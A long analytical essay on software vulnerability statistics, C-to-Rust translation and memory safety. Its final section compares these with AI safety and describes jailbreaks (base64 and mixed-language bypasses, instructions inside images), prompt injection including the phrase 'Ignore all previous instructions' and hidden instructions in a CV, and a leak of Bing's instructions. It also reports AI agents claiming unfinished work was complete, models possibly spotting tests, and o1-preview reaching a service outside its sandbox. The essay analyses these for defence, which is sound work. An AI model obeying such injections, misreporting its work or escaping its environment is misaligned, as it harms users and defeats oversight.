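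In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter examined 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long emphasised security. Of these, 87 were already in the system at the start of that period, and 61% of the code in the final version had not changed since then. Reports of the original vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6% of all the original vulnerabilities by the end of the period.

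The decline suggests that a mature system's old bugs do become scarcer. But Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so lower interest may explain part of the decline. Of seven models, including exponential ones, only a logarithmic model fit their data. In that model, discoveries slow down but never stop.

Better tools can also find more bugs in old code after discoveries have slowed. According to TechRadar's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans*, Claude Mythos found an exploitable bug that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. It must have entered the code around 1999, early in the period that Ozment and Schechter studied.

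Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. The overall density of known vulnerabilities fell in both projects, but the density in newly added code fluctuated without clear improvement. The researchers concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code. Both projects were fixing old vulnerabilities while adding new ones. The most recent versions also look safer than they are, because people have had less time to find their bugs.

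Fixes can add bugs too. In the kernel, each fix needed an average of about 0.08 further fixes within two years, because it was incomplete, introduced a new mistake or had some other problem. Beale estimates that the ratio over five years would reach 0.17 if the search continued at its 2026 intensity, which is still well below the ratio of one at which bug fixing would become self-perpetuating. A more immediate concern is that the share of fixes to older code with a record of testing fell from 12% to 7% in a year.

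Some researchers argue that the supply of vulnerabilities is unlimited. The dispute goes back to a distinction by the security analyst Dan Geer. If vulnerabilities are sparse, fixing one makes a program noticeably safer, but if they are dense, fixing one more hardly matters. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) set out to settle the question with a proof in *Vulnerability Abundance*. They wrote a 622-line C program that starts with eleven vulnerabilities and creates a new module with five more each time it runs. After k runs there are 11 + 5k vulnerabilities, so the total has no upper limit. They argue that each vulnerability could get its own number under the CVE rules, because each module is a separate component that its owner could fix independently.

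Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos anticipate the objection that a machine built to produce vulnerabilities is no guide to programmers' accidental mistakes. They reply that the proof requires only that the vulnerabilities exist, however they arose. That is enough for the theorem but not for a conclusion about Firefox. After any number of runs, their program has a finite number of vulnerabilities, and the number grows only because the program keeps adding code. The proof therefore illustrates the importance of newly introduced bugs but leaves open how many bugs an existing browser contains. They also stress that attackers exploit fewer than 6% of published vulnerabilities, so an endless supply of bugs would not mean endless attacks.

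If the bugs were running out, an equally good search would find fewer of them over time. By September 2026, finds had not peaked and fallen in this way for any age group of kernel code. Beale found that three curves fitted the year's data about equally well, but extending them to the end of 2027 put the rate of fixes to older code at about 5, 8 or 25 times normal. Even a levelling-off in fixes would not show that the bugs were running out, because developers might have reached the limit of what they could fix. In the long run, Mozilla's hope depends more on its plan to scan every change than on its search through old code, because changes keep introducing new bugs.

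### Translating old C into Rust automatically

If old code keeps producing vulnerabilities, replacing it becomes more attractive, because a Rust version also removes memory-safety bugs that nobody has found. The main obstacle has been the work involved. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) calls wholesale rewrites largely impractical because old codebases are large, have performance and certification requirements, and have other software that depends on them. TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to automate most of the translation.

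AI agents can now translate complete programs of moderate size. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called Reboot and applies it to six interpreters, which are programs that run code written in another language. Interpreters often process untrusted input and have had many memory-safety bugs.

Reboot first simplifies the C program. For a JavaScript interpreter called mujs, agents removed features such as regular expressions one at a time, until the program could do little more than print text. Each stage was a working program with its own tests. The agents then translated the smallest version into Rust and restored the features in reverse order, testing each time. Because the agents sometimes reported unfinished work as complete, other agents checked their claims, and the system prompted a person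 for help when it got stuck.

| Measure | Result for the six interpreters |
|---|---|
| Size of the C program | 6,000 to 23,000 lines |
| Supplied tests passed | 100% |
| Separate tests passed, which Reboot had never seen | 62% to 92% |
| Time | 28 to 90 hours |
| Cost | $460 to $1,780 |
| Requests for human help | 1 to 11, about five minutes each |
| Typical slowdown compared with C | 1.28 to 1.51 times for most programs |

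The researchers also put 20 of mujs's past vulnerabilities back into its C code before translating it to Rust. The translation eliminated the memory-safety bugs among them, including heap overflows and use-after-frees.

Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for much longer. If the cheapest translation was of the smallest program and the most expensive was of the largest, both cost about 8 cents a line. At that price, translating a billion lines, roughly as much C++ as Google has, would cost about $80 million. However, Reboot works on C, and C++ is much more complicated.

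Correctness is a harder problem. The translations failed between 8% and 38% of the tests that Reboot had not seen. In a browser, similar errors could break websites or change how a security check works. A translation loses the old program's memory-safety bugs, but because it is new code, it can introduce logic errors of the kind that years of use and repair had removed from the original.

Okhravi and colleagues explain that a Rust library can replace a C library in a larger program only if it keeps the same interface, which requires some unsafe Rust. One team's translation contained a safe version of a function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never used the safe version.

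When the C program contains a memory error, the translator also has to decide whether to reproduce the old behaviour or stop with an error message. Okhravi and colleagues have no general answer, but they consider silently changing the program's results the worst option.

Automatic translation already looks worthwhile for self-contained programs that handle untrusted input and have thorough tests. The parsers that Chrome's developers have been replacing with Rust versions are similar candidates for translation. It does not yet look worthwhile for a whole browser, which has millions of lines of interdependent C++, while the largest program that Reboot translated had 23,000 lines of C.

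## What the published counts can and cannot show

Android's record is the main large-scale evidence that changing languages reduces vulnerabilities. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to an estimated 36 in 2024. But Google changed more than its programming languages in those years, and published counts also depend on how hard people search for vulnerabilities and which ones each software maker decides to list.

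### Android changed its tools as well as its languages

Android's vulnerability count is harder to interpret because Android adopted the Scudo allocator, error-detecting tools and extra fuzzing in those years. According to Google, these prevented vulnerabilities in new code and exposed others in old code, so they both lowered and raised the count.

Scudo probably had little direct effect on the count. Vander Stoep wrote in 2025 that Google would continue to assign CVE numbers to bugs that Scudo makes harmless, and rate them severe enough to get fixed, because some phones use a different allocator. If Google followed the same rule earlier, the totals include those bugs.

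The speed of the decline suggests that memory-safe languages were not the only cause. Suppose that in 2019 developers were adding 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities a year, people were finding them at the same rate, and each lasted 2.5 years on average, as in Google's simulation. If developers had halved the number they added that year, people would still have found about 145 in 2022, because older bugs take years to find. Google reported 85. To reach that figure through changes in new code alone, developers would have had to cut the number they added by almost 90% in 2019. Yet memory-safe languages did not make up a majority of new code until Android 13, in 2022.

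This estimate is rough, and 2019 may have been an unusually bad year. But the estimate fits Google's suggestion that Android did better than the simulation because developers were also making the old code safer.

Chrome is a partial comparison because, like Android, it has a hardened allocator and extensive fuzzing, but most of its code is still C++. Memory-safety bugs made up about 70% of its serious vulnerabilities in the years after 2015, and 82% of all security fixes in version 156 in October 2026. Despite better tools, Chrome's mix of bugs did not change as Android's did, which supports Google's view that languages were a major factor. But Android also has far more Java than Chrome, so the two projects would differ even with identical tools.

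A breakdown of vulnerabilities by language would help. Google's 2022 post did not include one, which surprised a reader who commented on the news site LWN. Google's later posts give an overall vulnerability density for Rust and a historical one for C and C++, but no yearly figures for each language.

### The number behind the share

Dividing each of Google's counts by the matching share gives an estimate of all Android vulnerabilities that year. The last two columns below are calculated this way and are not Google's own figures.

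| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share | Implied total | Implied number of other vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% | 293 | 70 |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% | 236 | 151 |
| 2024, extrapolated | 36 | 24% | 150 | 114 |

The calculation works only if the count and the share cover the same vulnerabilities. They appear to in 2022, when both came from the security bulletins. The implied total of 236 is just under 20 a month, close to the 20 or so that Google reported. For 2019, the implied total is 24 a month, which is a little high but plausible. The 2024 figures come from Google (2024), which does not say whether the share covers every severity level. The estimate of 114 also assumes that other vulnerabilities continued to arrive at the same rate after September.

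If the estimates are right, the number of other vulnerabilities more than doubled by 2022 and then fell by a quarter. If it had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2024 would have been 34% instead of 24%. So about 10 points of the 52-point drop in that share came from the increase in other vulnerabilities, and the rest came from a decline in memory-safety vulnerabilities.

The number of other bugs is large partly because apps reach most of Android through interfaces written in Java, where vulnerabilities are mainly logic errors. Google therefore expected Java to be over-represented among these bugs. The use of Java does not explain why these bugs increased. The increase could reflect more code, more searching or both.

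The share and the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities can also move in opposite directions, as they did in 2023. This may have happened again in 2025, for which Vander Stoep gives only the share (under 20%) and not the number. If there were more than 180 vulnerabilities of all kinds that year, a share just below 20% would mean at least as many memory-safety vulnerabilities as in 2024.

### Android's bulletins in 2026

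Android's monthly totals became much harder to compare in July 2025. Until then, Google had put all the fixes that were ready into the next bulletin. According to Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025), the monthly bulletins now contain only fixes for high-risk vulnerabilities, such as those that attackers are already using. Most other fixes wait for the bulletins of March, June, September and December. This gives phone makers fewer patches to test each month. As a result of the change, the July 2025 bulletin was the first of 120 to list no vulnerabilities, while September's listed 119.

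The same pattern continued in 2026. heise online's *Patchday* (2026) reports a single fix in May and many in June. The later figures come from SecurityWeek's *Android’s September 2026 Updates Patch 180 Vulnerabilities* (2026), 窓の杜's *2026年11月のAndroidセキュリティ情報、216件の脆弱性* (2026) and Jornal 24 Horas' *Google corrige 216 falhas de segurança no Android em atualização* (2026).

| Bulletin in 2026 | All vulnerabilities | Android platform | Kernel and suppliers' components, such as chips |
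|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| August | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| September | 180 | 95 | 85 |
| October | 25 | No breakdown | No breakdown |
| November | 216 | 119 | 97 |

The ninefold jump in the published count between October and November does not mean that Android became nine times less secure. The new policy does not fully explain the jump either, because November isn't one of the quarterly months.

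November's total, about ten times the monthly average of 2022, greatly overstates the increase. Averaging over the five months spreads out the fixes that Google held back in the summer and gives 84 a month. Google's 2022 count may also have left out many bugs in suppliers' components. Counting only the Android platform gives 43 to 48 a month, a little more than twice the 2022 rate. The exact figure depends on how many of October's fixes belong to the platform.

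Better searching alone could explain a rise of that size, since AI agents were finding many more old bugs in other large programs in 2026. The rise is therefore not evidence that the language strategy has stopped working. The reports can't show that it is still working either, because none of them sorts the vulnerabilities by type.

Sorting them would require a clear rule. *Android 17 update fixes flaws that require no user interaction* (Arntz, 2026) describes a separate December bulletin with 85 fixes for the newest version of Android. One of the bugs is a logic error in a video decoder that can cause an out-of-bounds write, and another is a race condition that can corrupt memory. An analyst who classifies bugs by the programmer's original mistake might count neither as a memory-safety bug, while one who classifies them by their effect on memory would count both. The second rule is better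 for judging languages, because safe Rust would block the out-of-bounds write even if the programmer made the same logic error.

### Severity ratings and CVE numbers

Chromium's 70% figure for memory-safety bugs counted only bugs of high or critical severity. Google gives lower severity ratings to use-after-frees that MiraclePtr covers, so Chrome's memory-safety share can fall even if programmers make the same mistakes as before.

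In a hypothetical set of 100 high-severity bugs, 70 concern memory safety, and 35 of those are use-after-frees. If MiraclePtr covers 57% of the use-after-frees, as it did in the 2024 evaluation, 20 bugs drop to medium severity. That leaves 80 high-severity bugs, 50 of which concern memory safety, so the memory-safety share falls from 70% to about 63%. The real effect would be smaller, because the 57% excludes bugs inside the renderer.

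The lower rating is reasonable for showing how much danger users face, but misleading for measuring how often programmers make the mistake. Android's policy for Scudo comes closer to measuring how often the mistake is made, so even two Google products are not directly comparable.

Mozilla's practice of grouping bugs had a larger effect. Anyone who counted CVE numbers would have missed 99% of the internally reported bugs in Firefox 150.

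The search method also affects the mix of bugs found. Sanitizers give an AI agent a clear signal when it has triggered a memory error. A logic error in a permission check produces no such signal, so recognizing it requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. AI searches that use sanitizers may therefore find a larger share of the memory-safety bugs than of the logic errors. This could partly explain why Chrome's figure was 82% in October 2026, even though its developers were adding Rust and bounds checks.

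### Young Rust code and old C++ code

Vander Stoep estimated Rust's vulnerability density from one bug in 5 million lines and compared it with the density in C and C++ code, which people have spent far longer searching for bugs. Android had about 1.5 million lines of Rust in late 2022, so most of the Rust in the estimate was at most three years old.

The difference in age alone can't explain a gap this large. If developers added the newer Rust at a steady pace, people search it as hard as they search C++, and its vulnerabilities last 2.5 to 4.1 years on average, as in the studies described earlier, then people would have found about 30% to 40% of them by now. The true number would then be up to 3.5 times the known one. The count could also be low by chance, since finding one vulnerability is compatible with an expected number as high as 5.6, the top of the usual 95% range. With both corrections,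 the Rust code might have contained 20 vulnerabilities, or 4 per million lines, which is still 250 times fewer than the roughly 1,000 per million in C and C++.

The C and C++ figure may be too high for a fair comparison, because Google's 2022 examples, such as media and Bluetooth components, handle data from outside the phone and may not be typical. If the density in typical C++ were a tenth of that figure, it would still be 25 times Rust's under the cautious assumptions above.

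The assumption that people search Rust and C++ code for bugs with equal effort is the hardest to check. Bug hunters who expect to find little in Rust may spend their time on C++, and Google has not published how much effort goes into each. But developers also used Rust for difficult, important jobs. Android's early Rust code included Keystore2 (which manages encryption keys), the ultra-wideband software, and part of the system that runs virtual machines. Google says developers would otherwise have written these components in C++. The Rust count also includes a bug that Google says never reached the public. CVE-based counts for C++ would normally leave out such a bug.

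At one vulnerability per thousand lines, 1.5 million lines of C++ would have contained about 1,500 vulnerabilities. Google itself gave a more modest estimate in 2022, saying that Rust had probably prevented "hundreds" from reaching users.

### Evidence from outside Google

Microsoft, Amazon and the Linux kernel's developers all use Rust, but none of them appears to have published vulnerability counts like Android's, which cover several years before and after a change of language. Most of the evidence that the change works on a large scale therefore comes from one company, Google, which also promotes the strategy.

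Academic studies help explain how memory-safety bugs arise in Rust code, but not how often. *Rust for Secure Backend Development* (Chowdhury, Momin and Shahriyar, 2026) summarises two of them. Qin and colleagues found that memory-safety bugs in Rust projects often arise where safe and unsafe code interact. Xu and colleagues analysed Rust's CVEs and concluded that memory-safety problems persist, particularly when developers bypass the language's protections. Both findings fit the CrabbyAVIF bug, but neither gives a rate. Calculating one would require knowing how much Rust code the bugs came from and how hard people had searched it.

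Chowdhury and colleagues also review a study by Gasiba and Amburi, who judged how well several languages protect against 25 common kinds of software weakness:

| Language | Prevents by design | Partly protects | Does not protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 24% | 28% | 48% |
| Java | 20% | 28% | 52% |
| C++ | 0% | 24% | 76% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 48% covers weaknesses such as poor authentication, which Rust does nothing about. But these percentages are shares of the kinds of weakness, not of vulnerabilities. A program in which most of the bugs are buffer overflows would gain far more from Rust than the 24% suggests, and a website might gain less. Chowdhury and colleagues compiled small example programs to check two of the ratings, and the results matched. Such tests confirm that the protections work as designed, but real programs also contain unsafe code and calls to C libraries.

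### Whether attackers have moved to other bugs

Preventing memory-safety bugs would help less if attackers switched to other bugs. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days that Google knew attackers had used in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. These totals cover products from many companies and have stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021.

Memory-safety bugs made up roughly 35% (about 32) of the 90 exploited zero-days Google tracked in 2025, according to VPNCentral's *Google tracked 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, with enterprise targets rising fast*. This share can't be compared directly with the 78% that Google reported in 2022 for exploited Android vulnerabilities, because only 15 of the 90 zero-days were in mobile operating systems. Many of the others were in business products, where attackers may rely more on flaws such as command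 injection.

To find out whether attackers had switched methods on Android, researchers would need yearly updates of the 78% figure and the number of attacks. Google has not published these in its later posts on Android and Rust. Even these figures would include only detected attacks. Google thinks better browser security has reduced attacks on browsers, but it also warns that attackers have become better at hiding.

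Memory-safety bugs are still useful to attackers. In June 2026, basicsecurity (2026), an anonymous website that automatically sorts CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, classified 402 of 1,612 entries (25%) as memory-safety bugs. This was the largest class, ahead of injection with 314. The sorting is approximate and the catalogue covers many years, so these counts are weak evidence of recent trends.

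The bug hunts of 2026 have so far had no visible effect on the number of attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that attackers used about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The number of published CVEs grew sharply over the same period. VulnCheck cautions that evidence of exploitation often appears long after publication.

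Attackers are known to have used about 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities that VulnCheck attributes to AI-assisted discovery. Project Glasswing, a large AI-driven bug hunt, produced more than 23,000 reported findings, 126 published CVEs and one vulnerability that attackers are known to have used, so its results look very different depending on what people count.

Supporters of bug hunting can argue that the rate of exploitation is low because defenders fixed the bugs before attackers got to them. Sceptics can reply that attackers would never have used most of these bugs anyway. The counts fit both explanations, since nobody knows what would have happened without the fixes.

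### A comparison that would settle the question

The most convincing test would be an experiment in which a large software maker randomly assigned new components to Rust or C++, with equally experienced programmers, the same allocator and the same testing. For several years after release, the same people and AI agents would search both groups equally hard for vulnerabilities of every kind. Random assignment would deal with the possibility that developers choose Rust for easier tasks. No maker seems to have done this, and few would want to write important components in C++ just for an experiment.

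Software that exists in both languages, such as Chrome's parsers and Linux's Binder, allows an easier test. Researchers could give an AI agent the same amount of computing power to search each version, which is much simpler than ensuring that human experts try equally hard. They could also plant known bugs in both versions to measure how many the agent misses. The old version has had years of fixes, so a fair comparison would use a copy from when its code was as young as the Rust code is now. No published bug hunt appears to have made such a comparison.

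Google could answer much of the question from its own records by publishing, for each year since 2019, how many memory-safety vulnerabilities developers introduced per million new lines of C++, of Rust and of Java. Android's C++ developers also had the new testing tools. If vulnerabilities became much rarer in new C++ code, the tools explain a large part of the decline in Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities. If their density in new C++ barely changed while the amount of new C++ shrank, the change of language mainly explains the decline.

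## The argument that AI training should change instead of outputs being patched

The Rust compiler rules out most memory-safety bugs in new code, so developers don't have to find them one by one. Some AI researchers want a comparable change in how companies make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Companies usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In fine-tuning, developers train it on smaller sets of examples, some of which show how to refuse dangerous requests. Red teamers then try to make the model misbehave, and developers respond by fine-tuning it again or by filtering its inputs and outputs.

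Two kinds of attack come up repeatedly. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that a model should only process, such as an email to summarise, but instead follows as an instruction.

The argument for changing how developers make the model has five premises:

1. Red teaming finds failures one at a time.
2. A patch stops the attacks that testers found but leaves similar attacks working.
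3. The failures share a cause in how developers made the model.
4. Changing that cause would remove the whole class of failures.
5. Developers could establish that the class was gone without searching for every failure.

The evidence gets weaker towards the end of the list.

### Prompt injection compared with memory corruption

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) makes most of this argument and looks for lessons in the history of computer security. Its four authors include the neural-network pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

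A buffer overflow can let an attacker's data act as instructions, because a computer keeps both in the same memory. Large language models (LLMs) have a similar weakness. A chatbot's developer writes a system prompt setting out the chatbot's job and rules. The application adds the user's text to the end and passes everything to the model, with no strict boundary between the two parts. In the researchers' words, "LLM inputs are also LLM commands".

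Exploiting this took little skill. From September 2022 to July 2024, users could override the system prompts of OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". When a user tried a similar phrase on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, it replied that its instructions were confidential and then recited them. OpenAI then began training its models to give the developer's instructions priority, but jailbreaks continued to exploit the same confusion.

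Williams-King and colleagues conclude that defenders can't win this kind of contest by blocking one attack after another, and must build a different environment instead. For memory safety, that means using a memory-safe language or proving mathematically that the code is correct. But the researchers are too pessimistic about other defences. Although they write that no effective defence against memory corruption has withstood further scrutiny from attackers, MiraclePtr made more than half of Chrome's known use-after-frees unexploitable in the processes it covered.

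Safety fine-tuning has also been compared with security that engineers add to a finished system. One example is the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet companies use to tell one another where to send traffic. Its designers included no way to check these announcements, so a false one can divert traffic or make it disappear. Redesigning the system would be very expensive, so engineers add protections to the existing one. Safety fine-tuning likewise comes after pretraining, and a model can act on many more inputs than the fine-tuning examples can cover.

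Two tests illustrate the gaps. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to say what tools would cut down a stop sign, but accepted the question in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. The full GPT-4o refused a question about breaking into a car in both English and Japanese, but answered when the question was in Japanese with a request to reply in English. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's safety training included examples in each language but none that mixed them.

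Neither test shows much danger. The encoded answer was close to nonsense. The Japanese question asked how to break a car, not how to break into one, and the answer suggested a hammer. But GPT-4o had refused the same Japanese sentence without the request for English, so the tests do show that a small change in a request's form can prevent a refusal.

### What red teamers find and what patches cover

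Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six publicly reported red-teaming exercises. Testers with limited time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and more complicated risks may have gone untested. One exercise produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks, but even that many can miss whole kinds of failure.

A model might also behave differently during tests. Williams-King and colleagues point out that malicious software often checks whether it is running on a virtual machine, which researchers use for analysis, and does nothing suspicious if it is. A sufficiently capable model could look for similar signs that it is being tested.

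But one red-teaming finding can reveal a whole class of failures. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's AI Red Team, describes a model that accepted both text and images. It usually refused to help with illegal activities when testers typed the request, but often complied when they put the instructions in an image. That exposed a weakness in a whole type of input. The team also uses software called PyRIT to generate and score many variations of an attack. Testers still can't tell, however, when they have found every class of failure.

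There is good evidence that patches leave similar attacks working. Williams-King and colleagues cite a study of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences "generally ineffective". They also point to image classifiers, which attackers can fool with changes to a picture that people may not notice. About 9,000 papers on that problem have produced no satisfactory long-term defence. Filters that block known phrases do little better. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that attackers have infinite ways to rephrase "ignore previous instructions".

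However, fine-tuning can protect a model against attacks that weren't in the training data, whereas fixing one C++ bug rarely prevents others. Microsoft fine-tuned its Phi-3.5 models for safety only in English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. GPT-4o's behaviour in Japanese suggests that this transfer is unreliable, so developers have to test a patched model to learn what else the patch protects against.

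### Whether the failures share a cause

Prompt injections have a common cause. David C agrees with Williams-King and colleagues that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. For example, a job applicant's CV could contain hidden instructions to approve it, and an AI recruitment tool might follow them.

Separating instructions from data would not fix failures that have other causes, just as Rust doesn't fix poor authentication. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes an assistant that is told to email "Mike" about a project and picks the wrong Mike, with no attacker involved. Microsoft's team tested for another such failure, checking whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes when asked for a secretary and a boss.

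*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, AI and legal experts, traces AI vulnerabilities in general to complex interactions between the training data and the training algorithm. This explanation locates the cause in training but is too broad to help developers decide what to change.

### Whether developers can remove the cause

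Even where the cause is clear, removing it may be impossible in current models. David C makes this case by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run text as a command. The comparison is easiest to see in code:

```go
db.Query("SELECT name FROM staff WHERE id = " + input)  // input can become a command
db.Query("SELECT name FROM staff WHERE id = ?", input)  // input stays data
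```

In the second line, the programmer sends the command and the input separately, and the database never interprets the input as a command. This works because databases already process commands and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark some text as data or train the model to give it less weight, but David C thinks this only overlays a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

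This is a strong objection to relying on fine-tuning, but it applies to current designs. A future model might process instructions and data differently.

Such a change could also make models less useful. Microsoft's team found that larger Phi-3 models generally followed users' instructions better. This ability is a large part of what makes a model helpful, but it may also make the model easier to jailbreak. Musser and colleagues warn that retraining a model for security can worsen its performance on ordinary inputs. A C++ programmer who switches to Rust can still write the same kinds of programs, but a model that ignored every instruction in a document might not be able to follow a recipe or fill in a form.

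### Proving that a class of failures is gone

Williams-King and colleagues want developers to establish safety by proof or calculation, and they describe several proposals:

- **Guaranteed safe AI.** Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general framework for systems that are safe by design and come with quantitative guarantees.
- **Proof-carrying code.** Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI systems produce code together with a proof that it meets a requirement.
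- **Bounds on the probability of harm.** Bengio proposes a system that is uncertain both about how the world works and about what counts as harm. It would estimate an upper limit on the probability that an action does harm, so that it could act cautiously.
- **Uncertainty about what people want.** Russell shows that an AI system unsure of its users' goals would prefer to ask them before risking a harmful action.

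Proposals that use proofs depend on a proof being easier to check than to find. A neural network could suggest an action and supply a proof that the action is harmless, and a short, ordinary program could check the proof. Nobody would need to understand the network, and a valid proof would remain valid however capable the network became.

It is hard to decide what to prove. The researchers acknowledge that the most important theorems would involve concepts such as human intentions, which are hard to express mathematically. A proof about a simplified world also guarantees little about what happens where the simplification is wrong. Bengio's approach does not require certainty, but the limits it sets would be only as good as the system's estimates.

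High assurance is expensive even for ordinary software. Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program that cost about $30 million a year, or $75 a line, and had about four bugs in total (0.01 per thousand lines). At the 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines they give for average professional code, it would have had 6,000 to 20,000.

### Fine-tuning on known attacks is still patching

Developers can change a model's training and still be patching it. Microsoft's work on its Phi-3 models is a good example. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe a "break-fix" cycle:

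1. Developers assemble training examples and fine-tune the model to prefer good responses to bad ones.
2. They measure its behaviour on standard tests.
3. Red teamers look for new failures.
4. Developers add examples that address those failures, and the cycle starts again.

After several rounds, the models produced significantly less harmful content in a range of scenarios, but Haider and colleagues warn that they have the same fundamental limitations as other language models and may need further safeguards.

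Every round changed the training, but each one responded to failures that testers had found. The developers judged success by testing a sample of the model's behaviour. This resembles fixing a C++ program after each bug report, although the effects of fine-tuning can spread further than those of a bug fix.

A safe language enforces a property for every input, as Rust's bounds checks and Firefox's frozen prototypes do. The comparison therefore favours changes to AI systems that enforce a property over changes that only make good behaviour more likely, whether or not developers make them during training.

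### How Google nearly eliminated cross-site scripting

Cross-site scripting shows that class elimination can work for bugs other than memory errors. Suppose a website displays readers' comments with this line of JavaScript:

```js
page.innerHTML = "<p>" + comment + "</p>";
```

If an attacker posts a comment containing code, other readers' browsers may run it with access to those readers' accounts. Programmers can prevent this by making the special characters in the comment harmless, but they have to remember to do this everywhere the site uses outside text.

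Some operations are safe only under a condition, such as the text they use containing no code from outsiders. Google moved the responsibility for meeting these conditions from individual programmers to shared tools. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) explains that Google puts these operations inside a small module that makes sure the condition holds, and stops other code from using them directly.

For database queries, the module accepts only a type of text called `TrustedSqlString`. Programmers can build it only from pieces written in the program itself, so a query that includes a visitor's input as part of the command does not compile. For web pages, Google uses templates that automatically make outside text harmless and a browser feature called Trusted Types that blocks ordinary text from being used in dangerous places.

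Around 2014, a large Google application such as Gmail typically had tens of cross-site scripting vulnerabilities a year. Hundreds of applications built with the new tools have since together averaged fewer than one reported vulnerability a year. Google Photos, which used the tools from the start, has never had one reported. Google's database tools have had a similar effect, with no SQL injection vulnerabilities reported across hundreds of applications in more than a decade.

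These figures come from Google and count only reported vulnerabilities. But reports fell from tens a year in one application to less than one a year across hundreds of applications, and reduced searching is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Maintaining the approach also takes only a small team of security experts, who support thousands of developers.

### Four conditions that a trained model does not meet

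Rust and Google's web tools succeeded under the same four conditions:

| Condition | Memory safety in Rust | Cross-site scripting at Google |
|---|---|---|
| A precise definition of the bug | Using memory outside a valid block | Letting outside text run as code |
| A check on every program | The compiler, with bounds checks at run time | Automatic checks when developers build the program, and checks in the browser |
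| Safety as the default | Ordinary code can't follow raw pointers | Ordinary code can't use the risky operations |
| Few, marked exceptions | `unsafe` blocks | A list of modules that experts have approved |

A language model does not fully meet any of these conditions if the goal is to prevent harmful output in general.

A buffer overflow has a precise definition that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or values. Many AI harms, by contrast, are subjective according to Microsoft's team, which says that judging them requires detailed policies and that these policies will change as priorities change. Musser and colleagues describe a similar problem with facial recognition, where a person who wears sunglasses may be attacking the system or just avoiding the sun.

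A compiler can check every possible run of a program for certain errors because the source code describes what the program does. A model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that researchers only partly understand, so developers mostly test examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing a response, a long enough prompt can elicit it. Fine-tuning can make a harmful response very unlikely without making it impossible.

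A well-trained model refuses dangerous requests by default, but the right text can overcome this learned tendency. In contrast, no input to a finished Rust program can switch off the compiler's rules.

Exceptions to Rust's memory-safety checks are few and marked `unsafe`, so a reviewer can search a program for them. AI developers have no similar list of the prompts that will make a model do what it was trained not to do.

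Ordinary software around a model can come much closer to meeting the conditions. David C recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model's judgement, and endorses a rule from an online discussion that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to open private files or send messages. The rule defines the forbidden actions precisely, and a program checks every attempt and refuses by default. A prompt injection could still make the assistant write a misleading summary, but couldn't make it leak the files.

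In Google's guidance on AI agents (models that can take actions), Kern, Díaz and colleagues argue that fixed rules lack the context a versatile agent needs and can make it much less useful, while a model's own judgement can't yet provide robust guarantees. They recommend using both, rather than simply carrying over the method that had worked for websites. The analogy with memory-safe languages is therefore more convincing as an argument about the software around a model than about its training.

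Class elimination also assumes that programmers are trying to follow the rules. Kern notes that a determined programmer could defeat `TrustedSqlString` by rebuilding an attacker's text one letter at a time from approved pieces. Google's developers are very unlikely to do this, but an AI system under pressure to achieve a goal might. Williams-King and colleagues describe a hacking exercise in which the target computer failed to start. OpenAI's o1-preview found the service that controlled the test computers, which was outside its intended environment, and used it to start the target. Safeguards for such a system have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

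### Microsoft's case for repeated breaking and fixing

By October 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Reporting on this work, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete", and they consider it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety.

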